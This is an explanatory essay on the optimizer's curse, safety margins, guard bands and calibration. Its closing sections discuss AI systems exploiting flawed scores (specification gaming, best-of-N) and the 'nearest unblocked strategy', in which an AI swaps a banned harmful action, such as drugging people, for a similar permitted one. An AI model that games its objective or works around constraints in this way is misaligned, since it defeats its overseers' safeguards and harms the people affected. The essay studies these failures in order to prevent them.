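The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were equally spaced, but an error made their first results too optimistic. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the average overestimate at 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart, instead of the 0.22 first published. The overestimate falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard errors and 0.07 at three. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time at a spacing of one,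 92% at two and 98% at three.

Errors that all the options share do not contribute to the curse. If the designer tests every supplier's steel on a machine that reads 2% high, the error does not affect which supplier the designer chooses. The designer still has to allow for the error separately.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the chooser expected beforehand. Suppose the designer knows that suppliers' true averages vary around 25 with a standard deviation of 0.63, the same as the standard error of the tests. If one supplier's samples average 26, the two figures get equal weight and the best estimate is 25.5. Estimates adjusted this way are right on average, even for the chosen option, if the prior expectation is sound. Ben-Haim objects that the chooser may have no good source for that expectation. This could happen to a designer who is working with a new material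 rather than steel they have bought for years.

### Twenty candidates and a thousand

When there is a cutoff, a single unlucky measurement can let an unsafe option pass. Suppose a rod must have a strength of at least 100 kN, and strength tests have a standard error of 2 kN. A designer has 20 light designs, each with a true strength of 98 kN (one standard error below the cutoff), and a heavier design that is certain to pass. The designer tests them all and chooses the lightest that passes.

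A light design passes if its test reads at least 2 kN too high, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all 20 fail the test is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. The designer therefore has a 97% chance of choosing a rod that is too weak, even though the test rejects most of the weak designs.

A guard band of two standard errors raises the acceptance limit to 104 kN. A light design now passes only if its test result is at least 6 kN (three standard errors) too high.

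| Number of light designs | Chance that at least one passes at 100 kN | Chance that at least one passes at 104 kN | Guard band that keeps the chance at about 3% (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 8.9 |

Going from 20 designs to 1,000 requires widening the guard band by only about 2 kN. The increase is this small because very large errors are extremely rare on a normal curve. If the errors have thicker tails, as Freudenthal and Payne found for the strength of aircraft structures, the guard band has to grow much faster with the number of designs. The table also assumes independent errors. If all the designs shared the same error, 1,000 of them would be no more likely to produce a false acceptance than one.

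Another solution is to test the chosen design again. The first result was high partly because the designer selected for high results, but the error in the second test is independent of that choice. A chosen light design passes a second test at 100 kN only 16% of the time, which reduces the overall risk from 97% to 15%. The risk falls this far only if the designer uses the heavy design when the retest fails. If the designer instead retests the next light design that passed, and so on until one passes again, the chance of ending up with a weak rod is 40%.

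Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the optimizer's curse to budgets. Someone who picks the best plan whose estimated cost is within budget will tend to pick plans whose costs are underestimates, and may therefore choose one whose true average cost is over budget. They recommend limiting the chance that a plan goes over budget, and calculate how far the estimated chance can be from the true one for any plan on a list:

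δ = √(ln(2G/η)/(2n)),

where G is the number of plans, n is the number of independent observations, and η is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

One test uses a trial of an app that helps people drink less. The plans are 17 ways of deciding when to send users a notification, and the budget limits the total number of notifications. With 349 participants and η = 5%, δ is about 0.10. If the rule accepts plans with an estimated 20% chance of going over budget, the true chance could be as high as 30%. With 1,700 plans, δ would be only 0.13, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of plans. The guarantee covers random sampling error, but not errors in the model of how many notifications each plan sends.

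Any such margin gives up some benefit. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies how a government should choose who is eligible for a programme when it has to estimate the cost. Sun proves that, under fairly general conditions, no method can guarantee both staying within the budget and achieving the greatest affordable benefit, even with a large sample. The difficulty arises when the best eligibility rule costs exactly the budget. If costs were very slightly higher, the rule would be over budget but the data would look almost the same, so a method that reliably picks the rule when it is affordable will often pick it when it is not.

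Sun therefore proposes a tightened budget for policymakers who must not overspend. In an example based on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, the rule chosen under this budget put eligibility below its current level. Costs varied so much between households that the data were not enough to confirm that a more generous rule was affordable.

### Accurate models can still mislead an optimizer

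More data shrinks random errors, but even a very accurate model may not solve the problem, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Their simplest example has a single setting between 0 and 1. The outcome rises steadily with the setting until just before 1, then drops to zero.

Suppose the setting controls a heat treatment for steel rods. The strength of a rod rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 kN as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to zero at 1 because the steel becomes brittle. The designer tests very many rods at random settings and fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in strength, and its typical error is only 5.8 kN. The line is highest at a setting of 1, where it predicts a strength of 99.5 kN but the real strength is zero.

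A margin of twice the typical error would not prevent this choice. If the rod has to hold 80 kN, the prediction exceeds the requirement by 19.5 kN, much more than the 11.6 kN margin. Large errors occur at only about 1% of settings, so they barely affect the model's average accuracy, but the optimizer picks those settings.

Analysts often try to avoid the optimizer's curse by choosing an option with a model fitted to half their data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half. This works when the errors are random, but here both halves produce the same straight line and the same wrong prediction. Testing real rods at a setting of 1 would expose the mistake.

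Published studies of algorithms that match refugees to cities had predicted employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated data similar to those in the studies, but in which no matching could do better than random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. The published gains may be real, and one of the original teams later established gains with a method that does not depend on a model's predictions. But model-based evaluation could not have distinguished real gains from imaginary ones. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that Bastani and colleagues reviewed, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

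An optimizer can also stay closer to options that people have already tried. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) weigh a policy's predicted gain against the chance that a later test will confirm it. The policy most likely to pass the test stays close to the one that produced the data and improves on it slightly.

### Margins that cover 90% of random options

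*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a statistical safety margin when an optimizer uses it. Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a fitted model that predicts the safety score quickly. They can use conformal prediction to set a margin for the surrogate's errors.

The method runs the true simulation on a random sample of, say, 99 options and ranks them by how much the surrogate overestimates their safety. The margin is the 90th smallest overestimate. If another option is drawn at random, its overestimate is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the margin covers it 90% of the time, however the errors are distributed.

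The guarantee applies to an option drawn at random. Thind and colleagues prove that it implies nothing about the option an optimizer chooses. Their proof uses a square of options (u, v), where u and v are each between 0 and 1. In the notation used for the rod, the true safety score is 1 − u − v and the cutoff is 0. The surrogate leaves out u and predicts 1 − v, so it overestimates safety by exactly u.

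Because u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a margin of about 0.9 covers 90% of random options. The tightened constraint is then 1 − v ≥ 0.9, or v ≤ 0.1. Every objective in the example rewards a larger v, so the optimizer always chooses v = 0.1. Some objectives also reward a larger u and others a smaller one:

- If the objective rewards a smaller u, the optimizer chooses u = 0. The true score is 0.9, which is safe.
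- If it rewards a larger u, the optimizer chooses u = 1. The true score is −0.1, which is below the cutoff.

The share of unsafe choices is the share of objectives that reward a larger u, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% makes the margin 0.99, and the optimizer then chooses v = 0.01. At u = 1 the true score is −0.01, so the shortfall is smaller but just as frequent. If the surrogate predicts ½ − v instead, its errors average zero and the optimizer makes the same choices, so the result does not depend on the surrogate overestimating the true score everywhere.

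Statisticians usually correct for a sample from the wrong population by reweighting it. If an optimizer chose one kind of option three times as often as it appeared in the random sample, the errors on those options would count three times as much in setting the margin. Thind and colleagues prove that this correction cannot be used when the optimizer stops on the tightened cutoff. In the square, the cutoff is the line v = 0.1. A line has no area, so a random sample has zero probability of landing exactly on it, and zero times any weight is still zero. The problem remains even if only some of the choices are on the cutoff. In one of their experiments, 64% of the choices on one task and 70% on another were within one part in a million of the cutoff.

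These proofs show that the margin can fail, but not how often it does. Thind and colleagues therefore tested it on three engineering problems, using simulators to check whether each chosen option met the requirement. They ran five versions of each problem, with 200 objectives per version.

| Problem | Requirement | Violations without the margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Minimum output of benzene | 48.8% | 48.5% |
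| Williams–Otto chemical plant | Minimum flow of product | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | Minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin covered between 89% and 94% of random options, as intended, but it hardly changed how often the optimizer's choices broke the requirement. Six of the 15 runs had slightly more violations with the margin than without it. The margin was probably small because the surrogates were already conservative at most of the points used to fit them, which left little typical error to cover. In two runs the margin was slightly negative, which loosened the constraint.

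### What causes the loss of coverage

In a separate experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant, Thind and colleagues tested whether the optimizer was responsible. They did 30 runs in total, using several combinations of surrogate and margin. The margins covered between 89.5% and 99% of random options. At the options the optimizer chose, coverage was below 90% in 26 of the 30 runs, and in the worst run it was 17%. If a chosen option is exactly on the tightened cutoff and the margin doesn't cover it, the option violates the real cutoff.

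Coverage fell mostly because the optimizer found particular places along the cutoff where the surrogates overestimated safety, not because the surrogates were less accurate near the cutoff in general. Thind and colleagues tested this by drawing random options about as close to the tightened cutoff as the chosen ones. In almost every run, the margin covered a larger share of these than of the optimizer's choices, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

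They also added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the cutoff and towards a fixed safe point. As they strengthened the penalty, coverage rose, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This is good evidence that the pressure to improve the objective causes the loss of coverage. But the penalty pulls all the choices towards the same point, so full coverage may partly reflect the surrogate's accuracy around that point. The comparison with random options near the cutoff does not have this weakness.

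A larger margin can help, but it affects every choice. On the reactor, Thind and colleagues raised the target coverage from 90% to 99%. With one type of surrogate, the margin then covered all the chosen options, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse. With a neural network surrogate, the objective values were 3% to 12% worse, and the margin still covered only 76% to 96% of the chosen options.

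### Calibrating on the chosen options

Thind and colleagues' remedy, selected-risk calibration (SRC), tests the margin on options that the optimizer has chosen. The aim is to limit the selected risk, which is the chance that the option chosen for a random objective violates the true requirement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Prepare several types of margin. Some are constant, while others are larger where the surrogate is likely to be less accurate. Adjust their sizes so that each gives up the same amount of performance on average.
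2. Run the optimizer with each margin on 300 objectives, simulate the chosen options, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin and run the optimizer on 300 new objectives.
4. Simulate the new choices and certify the margin only if few enough of them are violations.

Each trial in the last step consists of a random objective and the option the optimizer chooses for it. The trials are independent, so ordinary sampling statistics apply even though the options are far from random. If the optimizer exploits a weakness in the surrogate, the resulting violations show up in the trials and are counted. New objectives are essential because luck partly determined which margin was selected in the second step, as in the optimizer's curse.

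The main study used a target risk of 12% and tested 40 margins. A margin passed if it had at most 19 violations in 300 trials. A margin with a true risk above 12% would average more than 36 violations, and its chance of having 19 or fewer would be below 1 in 800. Across all 40 margins, the chance of wrongly passing at least one is therefore at most 5%.

SRC certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues checked 22 of these on 200 further objectives each, and none had a violation rate above 5%. They also checked 8 of the 12 rejected margins, whose rates were between 13% and 20%. When they repeated the certification with new objectives, 39 of the 40 decisions stayed the same. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. To give confidence in the margins it accepts, the test sets a limit of 19 violations, which is only 6.3% of the trials, so it will often reject a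 margin whose true risk is, for example, 9%.

Thind and colleagues also designed a more elaborate margin, fitted partly to the surrogate's errors at chosen options. They compared it with earlier methods that gave up the same amount of performance, including C-MICL, which scales a conformal margin to the predicted error at each option. The table shows violation rates at the largest of the three performance budgets, the amount C-MICL normally gives up.

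| Margin | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted partly to chosen options | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL with the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Conformal margin plus a constant | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Conformal margin weighted by local error | 38% | 21% | 8% |

Across all budgets and methods, the new margin matched or beat the alternative on violations in 57 of 62 comparisons. The third row suggests that much of the gain on the reactor came from the extra data, while on the other two problems the way the margin used the data mattered more. On the Hanoi network, some simpler methods did slightly better, perhaps because the surrogate there was already much more accurate. Thind and colleagues did not certify these margins. At a quarter of the budget, the new margin's violation rates were 42%, 18% and 35%, so a 12% target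 would have ruled it out on all three problems.

SRC needs 1,800 simulator runs for each certificate, 1,500 to choose among five margins and 300 to certify the chosen one. Engineers could have used those runs to improve the surrogate. Low risk targets also require many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a single margin has a selected risk below 1 in 1,000, the target used for the rod, an engineer would need about 3,000 certification trials without a violation.

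A certificate also applies only to the conditions of the test. If 10% of future objectives come from a different source, the selected risk could be up to 10 percentage points higher. Because the risk is an average, a margin certified at 12% could fail much more often for one kind of objective. A new optimizer, or the same one with more starting points, may find different weaknesses and needs a new certificate. The method relies on the simulator being correct. If the simulator models every load as hanging exactly at the centre of a rod, SRC will not reveal rods that fail when the load is off centre.

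### Guard bands when production shifts

Calibration laboratories have a milder version of this problem. The usual guard-band formulas assume that production is centred between the two tolerance limits. Delker and Peguero calculated that shifts of up to half the distance from the centre to one limit make almost no difference to the guard band needed. With larger shifts, the formulas could allow more than their target maximum of 2% false acceptances, even with an instrument precise enough that laboratories would normally use no guard band.

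They propose a new acceptance limit,

A = L × (1 − 1.1/(5 × TUR − 3)),

where L is the tolerance and TUR is the test uncertainty ratio. The formula keeps false acceptances at or below 2% for shifts of up to 1 − 1/TUR of the tolerance. They allow for larger shifts when the ratio is high because a large shift with a poor instrument would usually reveal itself through many faulty items.

Suppose a factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of their target, and its meter has a ratio of 4. The new formula gives an acceptance limit of 0.2 × (1 − 1.1/17), or 0.187 ohms, and covers shifts of up to 0.15 ohms. Method 6, the standard formula, gives 0.197 ohms. If production shifts by the full 0.15 ohms and has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of the resistors are faulty.

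| Rule | Acceptance limit (ohms) | Faulty resistors accepted per 1,000 made | Good resistors rejected per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 0.200 | 35 | 61 |
| Method 6 | 0.197 | 30 | 70 |
| Delker and Peguero's formula | 0.187 | 18 | 113 |

The new formula meets the 2% target, but only by rejecting many more good resistors. Delker and Peguero recommend it when the manufacturer knows or suspects that the shift is large, or doesn't know where its production is centred. If the shift is less than half the tolerance, the usual formulas are adequate and reject fewer good resistors.

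A shift in average production is easier to correct for than the problem Thind and colleagues studied. The shift puts more resistors near the limit but does not change the meter's errors, so a moderately wider guard band is enough. An optimizer using a surrogate can select the options where the surrogate's errors are largest, and these may be far larger than any in a random sample. Even for resistors, the new formula covers shifts only up to 75% of the tolerance at a ratio of 4. A manufacturer that moved its average all the way to the limit to save money would exceed that range, and half of its resistors would be faulty before inspection.

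## Changing what is maximized instead of moving the cutoff

Tightening the cutoff does not change the objective, so the optimizer still stops exactly at whatever cutoff the designer sets. The designer could instead change the objective to reward surplus safety, dropping the premise that it gets no credit, which is one of the four behind this result. The search may then stop before it reaches the cutoff.

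### Rewarding distance from the cutoff

A fixed reward for each spare kilonewton does not help. If it is worth less than the steel needed, the best rod is still 4 cm², and if it is worth more, no rod is thick enough. The reward has to be large near the cutoff and shrink as the surplus grows, as a logarithm does. Let p be the price of a square centimetre of steel and μ the weight that the designer gives to spare strength. The designer then minimizes

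pA − μ ln(25A − 100).

At the best A, a little more steel costs exactly as much as the extra strength is worth, so p = 25μ/(25A − 100). The surplus strength is therefore

25A − 100 = 25μ/p.

With μ = 2 and p = 1, the surplus is 50 kN and the rod has a cross-section of 6 cm². No positive μ puts the rod on the cutoff, because the logarithm falls without limit as the surplus approaches zero. The gap lasts only if μ stays fixed. Optimization software often uses the same formula, called a logarithmic barrier, but shrinks μ towards zero so that the answer approaches the cutoff from the safe side.

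If the price of steel doubles, the surplus halves to 25 kN and the best rod shrinks from 6 cm² to 5 cm², which raises its chance of failure from 0.07% to 3.9%. A fixed margin of 50 kN would keep the rod at 6 cm² at any price.

The price of steel affects the design much less when the reward is based on the actual danger. Suppose a failure costs as much as 330 cm² of steel did at the original price, and the designer minimizes the cost of the steel plus the expected cost of failure. The best rod is again about 6 cm². Doubling the price of steel shrinks the rod only to 5.84 cm², which leaves a surplus of 46 kN. This reward requires the probability of failure, which designers often don't know. The logarithm doesn't require it, but the size of the gap it leaves has no particular connection to the danger.

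Both rewards depend on estimated strength, so the optimizer gains as much from an overestimate as from real strength. Among the ten suppliers with equally strong steel, the highest estimate is typically 26 kN/cm², while the true strength is 25. With the logarithmic reward, the designer buys a 5.85 cm² rod from the supplier with the highest estimate and expects a surplus of 52 kN, but gets 46 kN. Thind and colleagues avoided this problem when they used a penalty to move an optimizer away from the cutoff, because their penalty rewarded closeness to a fixed safe point instead of a high predicted score.

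### Exchanging the objective and the constraint

The designer can also set a maximum weight and look for the strongest rod within that limit. If the client accepts up to 4.71 kg per metre, the strongest rod has a cross-section of 6 cm² and a strength of 150 kN. Minimizing weight with a strength cutoff of 150 kN gives the same rod. The two methods give different results once the steel changes.

| Strength of the steel (kN/cm²) | Lightest rod that holds 150 kN | Strongest rod within 4.71 kg per metre |
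|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 6.67 cm², 150 kN | 6 cm², 135 kN |
| 25 | 6 cm², 150 kN | 6 cm², 150 kN |
| 27.5 | 5.45 cm², 150 kN | 6 cm², 165 kN |

Better steel makes the rod lighter when the designer minimizes weight, and safer when the designer maximizes strength. In the second case, though, weaker steel reduces the safety margin. A tight weight limit can also make even the strongest possible rod unsafe. With a limit of 2.83 kg per metre, that rod holds only 90 kN. The designer therefore still needs to set a minimum strength, even though the search no longer moves the design towards it.

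The rod now has no margin on weight, for the same reasons that it had no margin on strength before. If finished rods vary slightly in weight, about half will exceed 4.71 kg per metre. This is a good trade when a few extra grams do little harm, but a poor one if the weight limit is itself a safety limit, such as the most that a crane can lift.

Maximizing safety also does not protect the designer from a bad model. In the heat-treatment example, a designer who maximized predicted strength would choose the setting that makes the steel brittle.

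### Info-gap robustness

In info-gap theory, designers maximize tolerance for error. An info-gap is the difference between what designers know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim (2016) recommends that designers with poor knowledge choose among adequate designs by robustness instead of cost. The most robust design is the one that can tolerate the largest errors in the models and still meet the requirements.

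Ben-Haim (2024), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, proposes this as a response to the curse that does not need prior probabilities. In his simplest version, the robustness of an option is

(estimated value − required value) / error scale,

or zero if this is negative. The error scale says how uncertain the option is compared with the others. For the rod, the scale can be 10 kN for the load and 2 kN per square centimetre for the steel. If both err in the dangerous direction at once, the rod survives errors of up to

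(25A − 100)/(2A + 10)

times these amounts. This is the distance that Crespo and colleagues used to measure robustness. It is zero for the 4 cm² rod, 1.25 for 5 cm² and 2.27 for 6 cm².

A design whose predicted performance only just meets the requirement has no robustness, because the smallest unfavourable error makes it fail. Ben-Haim calls this "zeroing". Lowering the requirement increases robustness, at a rate that differs between designs. For the rod, robustness always rises with thickness, so the designer also has to set a weight limit. The most robust rod is then exactly at that limit, as in the previous method.

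Suppose the designer can make a 5 cm² rod from ordinary steel or from a new alloy. The ordinary rod has an estimated strength of 125 kN and an error scale of 10 kN, while the alloy rod has an estimated strength of 150 kN and an error scale of 25 kN. If the rod must hold 100 kN, the ordinary rod has a robustness of 2.5 and the alloy rod only 2. If it must hold 120 kN, the ordinary rod's robustness falls to 0.5 and the alloy rod's to 1.2, so the alloy is the better choice.

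Ben-Haim finds the same reversal in the choice of whether to polish a drilled hole in a metal plate. Around the edge of a perfectly circular hole, the predicted stress is 2.0 times the stress elsewhere, but drilling can leave small blemishes that raise it. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly uneven, which raises the predicted ratio to 2.9. The predictions alone favor leaving the hole unpolished. That choice is also more robust if the ratio has to stay below about 3.3, but polishing is more robust if a higher ratio is acceptable.

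The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) that the theory searches outward from an estimate that may be a wild guess under severe uncertainty, and that it ignores most of the range where the truth could lie. Suppose a rod supports a machine that should run at about 1,000 revolutions a minute but might run at anything up to 2,000. One design shakes itself apart between 1,050 and 1,060, and another at every speed above 1,100. The second has twice the robustness, because its first failure is 100 revolutions from the estimate instead of 50. But it fails at 90% of the speeds between 1,000 and 2,000, while the first design fails at only 1%.

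This objection is serious when the estimate is poor and failure can occur in isolated bands. It matters less for the rod's strength, because a rod that fails at one load also fails at every heavier one.

Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* also calls the robustness model "a Maximin model in disguise". Maximin, an older rule, picks the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires knowing how large the errors can be, while info-gap theory requires knowing what performance is needed, and that the two can favor different options. For the two 5 cm² rods, if errors can reach twice the scale, the worst strengths are 105 kN for ordinary steel and 100 kN for the alloy, so maximin picks ordinary steel. With a requirement of 120 kN, info-gap theory picks the alloy. Both men have a point. The robustness formula does look for the worst case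 within each distance from the estimate, but uses it to find how large the errors can get before the option fails the requirement.

Ben-Haim also claims that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust option is the most likely to succeed, so a designer can maximize the chance of success without knowing any probabilities. This is true if every option's errors follow the same distribution once divided by that option's error scale, but it can be false otherwise. For example, if the scales are standard deviations, a rod with a robustness of 3 fails about 0.7% of the time when its errors have the thick tails that Freudenthal and Payne used for aircraft. A rod with a robustness of 2.6 and normal errors fails only 0.5% of the time. The designer also needs some knowledge of likely errors to choose the error scales, and doubling an option's scale halves its robustness.

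In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a related worry about a method from the research organisation RAND for choosing policies that do well enough across many possible futures. To say that one policy succeeds in "more" futures than another, we need a way to weigh the futures, and those weights look much like the probabilities the method was meant to avoid.

### Settling for good enough

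A more radical response is to stop maximizing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as an alternative to finding the best option, and Clausen and Cantwell distinguish two versions of it. In one, any option at or above a chosen level is a rational choice. In the other, the chooser stops looking once an option reaches that level.

Suppose a designer will accept any rod that holds 100 kN and weighs at most 5 kg per metre, and tries sizes at random until one passes. The chosen size is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6.37 cm², so the gap above the 100 kN cutoff depends on chance and averages about 30 kN. The rod fails about 9% of the time on average, much less often than the lightest permitted rod but far more often than one of 6 cm².

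Clausen and Cantwell describe safety factors as satisficing on safety alone, like a drug maker that finds a drug safe enough and then tries to make it cheaper. Cutting the cost brings back the pressure on the cutoff. Each cheaper process only has to keep the drug safe enough, so the company can use up any surplus safety it started with. Satisficing keeps a gap here only if the company also stops at a good enough cost, or stops changing the drug.

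Clausen and Cantwell also report the philosopher Henry Richardson's objection that satisficing is incoherent as an account of what makes a choice rational. If an option's value includes everything that matters, knowingly choosing a worse option makes no sense. If that value leaves something out, the chooser is giving up some of one good for another, an ordinary trade-off that needs no special theory.

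One reply is that satisficing is a method for making decisions, not a definition of the right decision. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that safety factors work this way, since drivers, for example, have no time to calculate the ideal following distance. This answers Richardson's first point, but satisficing is not always easier, because someone may have to examine every option before finding one that is good enough.

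Defenders can also accept the second half of the objection. An engineer who chooses a heavier rod than necessary accepts extra weight in exchange for protection against errors, and this is not a mistake just because it is an ordinary trade-off. The objection is a bigger problem for the philosopher Michael Slote's view, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it. On that view, a person may sell a house for a good enough price even when they would prefer a higher one and could get it with no extra effort.

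Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as necessary but not sufficient, so that the chooser can decide among satisfactory options on other grounds. This avoids choosing an option that is worse than another in every way. But choosing the lightest satisfactory rod repeats the two-step choice that put the rod at the cutoff, while choosing the most robust one, as in info-gap theory, keeps the surplus.

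They also offer a positive argument for thresholds, based on voting. In one example, each plausible set of probabilities votes on climate policy. If each voter backs only the best policy, a tax wins with 40% of the votes because two similar mixtures of tax and subsidy split the other 60%, even though most voters prefer either mixture to the tax. A mixture can win if voters instead approve every policy that is good enough.

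### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard a chooser optimizes. It starts with a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions that people would be likely to take, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea for AI systems in a paper summarized in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that studies the risks of advanced AI.

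Suppose experienced designers choose rods evenly spread between 5 and 8 cm², which fail 0.34% of the time on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the lightest tenth, between 5 and 5.3 cm². Its rods fail 2.4% of the time, about seven times as often as the designers' rods, but they have at least 25 kN to spare. That gap exists only because the designers chose no rods thinner than 5 cm². If they had chosen rods between 4 and 7 cm², the quantilizer would have picked rods close to the cutoff.

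The failure rate could not have risen more than tenfold, because restricting the choice to the top tenth multiplies the probability of any option, and therefore the expected harm, by at most ten. For the top fraction q, the limit is 1/q. This limit holds even for harms that nobody has measured, provided that harm is never counted as negative, whereas full maximization has no such limit.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how useful this limit is with an example. An AI system produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scoring rule gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third output has the highest score but the lowest quality. Applying quantilizers to these numbers gives the following results.

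| Rule | Chance of the third output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection improves the result because the score is informative about the two common outputs, but stronger selection picks the exception more often. A designer who doesn't know how rare the exception is can't tell which q is best.

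Developers of language models use similar methods. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can be picked only if it is among the drafts, so its chance of being picked is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draft. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) uses a softer version that picks a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked, because staying close to the original model may help prevent the system from exploiting the scoring rule.

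Staying close to the original distribution does not help if that distribution already contains the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effects of optimization on a small artificial set of outputs with an average true reward of 0.31. With one flawed score, optimization raised the true reward to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. With another, which overrated an output that was easy to reach from the start, the true reward fell as optimization increased. Even a method that could steer the system in only a few ways ended at 0.04.

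*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the objective's errors. If the unmeasured effects can be very good as well as bad, the trusted distribution may be acceptable on average only because of a few excellent options. Suppose 99 of 100 designs each do 1 unit of unmeasured harm, and the last brings 99 units of unmeasured benefit. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer that discards the last design can pick only harmful ones.

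Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a program had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer learned to lean until the robot fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and beat the maximizer on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

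MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose an accident requires three bad decisions in a row, each of which a person makes 1% of the time. The chance of all three is 1 in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each decision separately, each bad choice can become ten times as likely, and the accident 1,000 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans would limit the accident's increase to ten times, but that requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

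### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers might instead try to make an AI agent safe by forbidding each harmful action they discover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a former website about AI alignment and mathematics, argues that an agent will tend to replace a forbidden action with the most similar one that the rule allows.

Its example is an AI that tries to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for this, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it plans to invent a new one. After they forbid it to administer any drug by force, it considers building another machine or paying people to do so, and advertising heroin. Each rule blocks the plan that prompted it, but the same result still scores well under the objective.

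Part of this follows from the argument about cutoffs. Suppose the agent's favourite action is forbidden, any clearly permitted action can be changed slightly to get closer to what the agent wants, and the agent gains nothing by staying well clear of the ban. A good search then ends at the edge of the ban, as the Japanese carmakers' designs ended just above the weight steps. Arbital similarly describes people who respond to a new law by barely complying.

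The claim that the new action will resemble the old one needs a further assumption. When an objective has two peaks, the best permitted option can be far from the forbidden one, as with the mass-produced 5 cm² rod. Similarly, forbidding heroin might lead the AI to tell better jokes instead of switching to cocaine. The drug example assumes that many different actions have almost the same effect, so blocking one leaves others that score nearly as well. It does not rely on small steps, since no continuous path leads from heroin to cocaine.

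The argument also depends on the new action being harmful. If a ban covers everything harmful, an agent at its edge does no harm except through errors. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check all nine squares to confirm that no other is equivalent to it. According to Arbital, the real world has too many possibilities to check, and what people value is too complicated to write down completely. The problem then returns whenever the agent becomes capable enough to find new options, just as a supplier's new 4.1 cm² rod reduced the designer's surplus.

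Widening a ban has the same weakness as tightening a constraint. Banning all psychoactive drugs instead of only heroin leaves a margin against similar chemicals but none against paying someone else to supply them. Arbital therefore recommends listing the kinds of action that are allowed instead of the ones that are banned. This rules out dangerous methods that nobody has considered, but also some good ones. A maximizer can still exploit any mistake in the list.

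In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the argument but doubts that it describes systems anyone would build. He finds maximizing a simple goal and patching it with penalties so unpromising that he expects reasonable developers to try something else, such as agents that do what a person would approve of. The reply is that these agents would probably also maximize something over a very large set of options once someone worked out the details. The argument applies to an agent to the extent that it does this, whether or not its programmers gave it an explicit goal.
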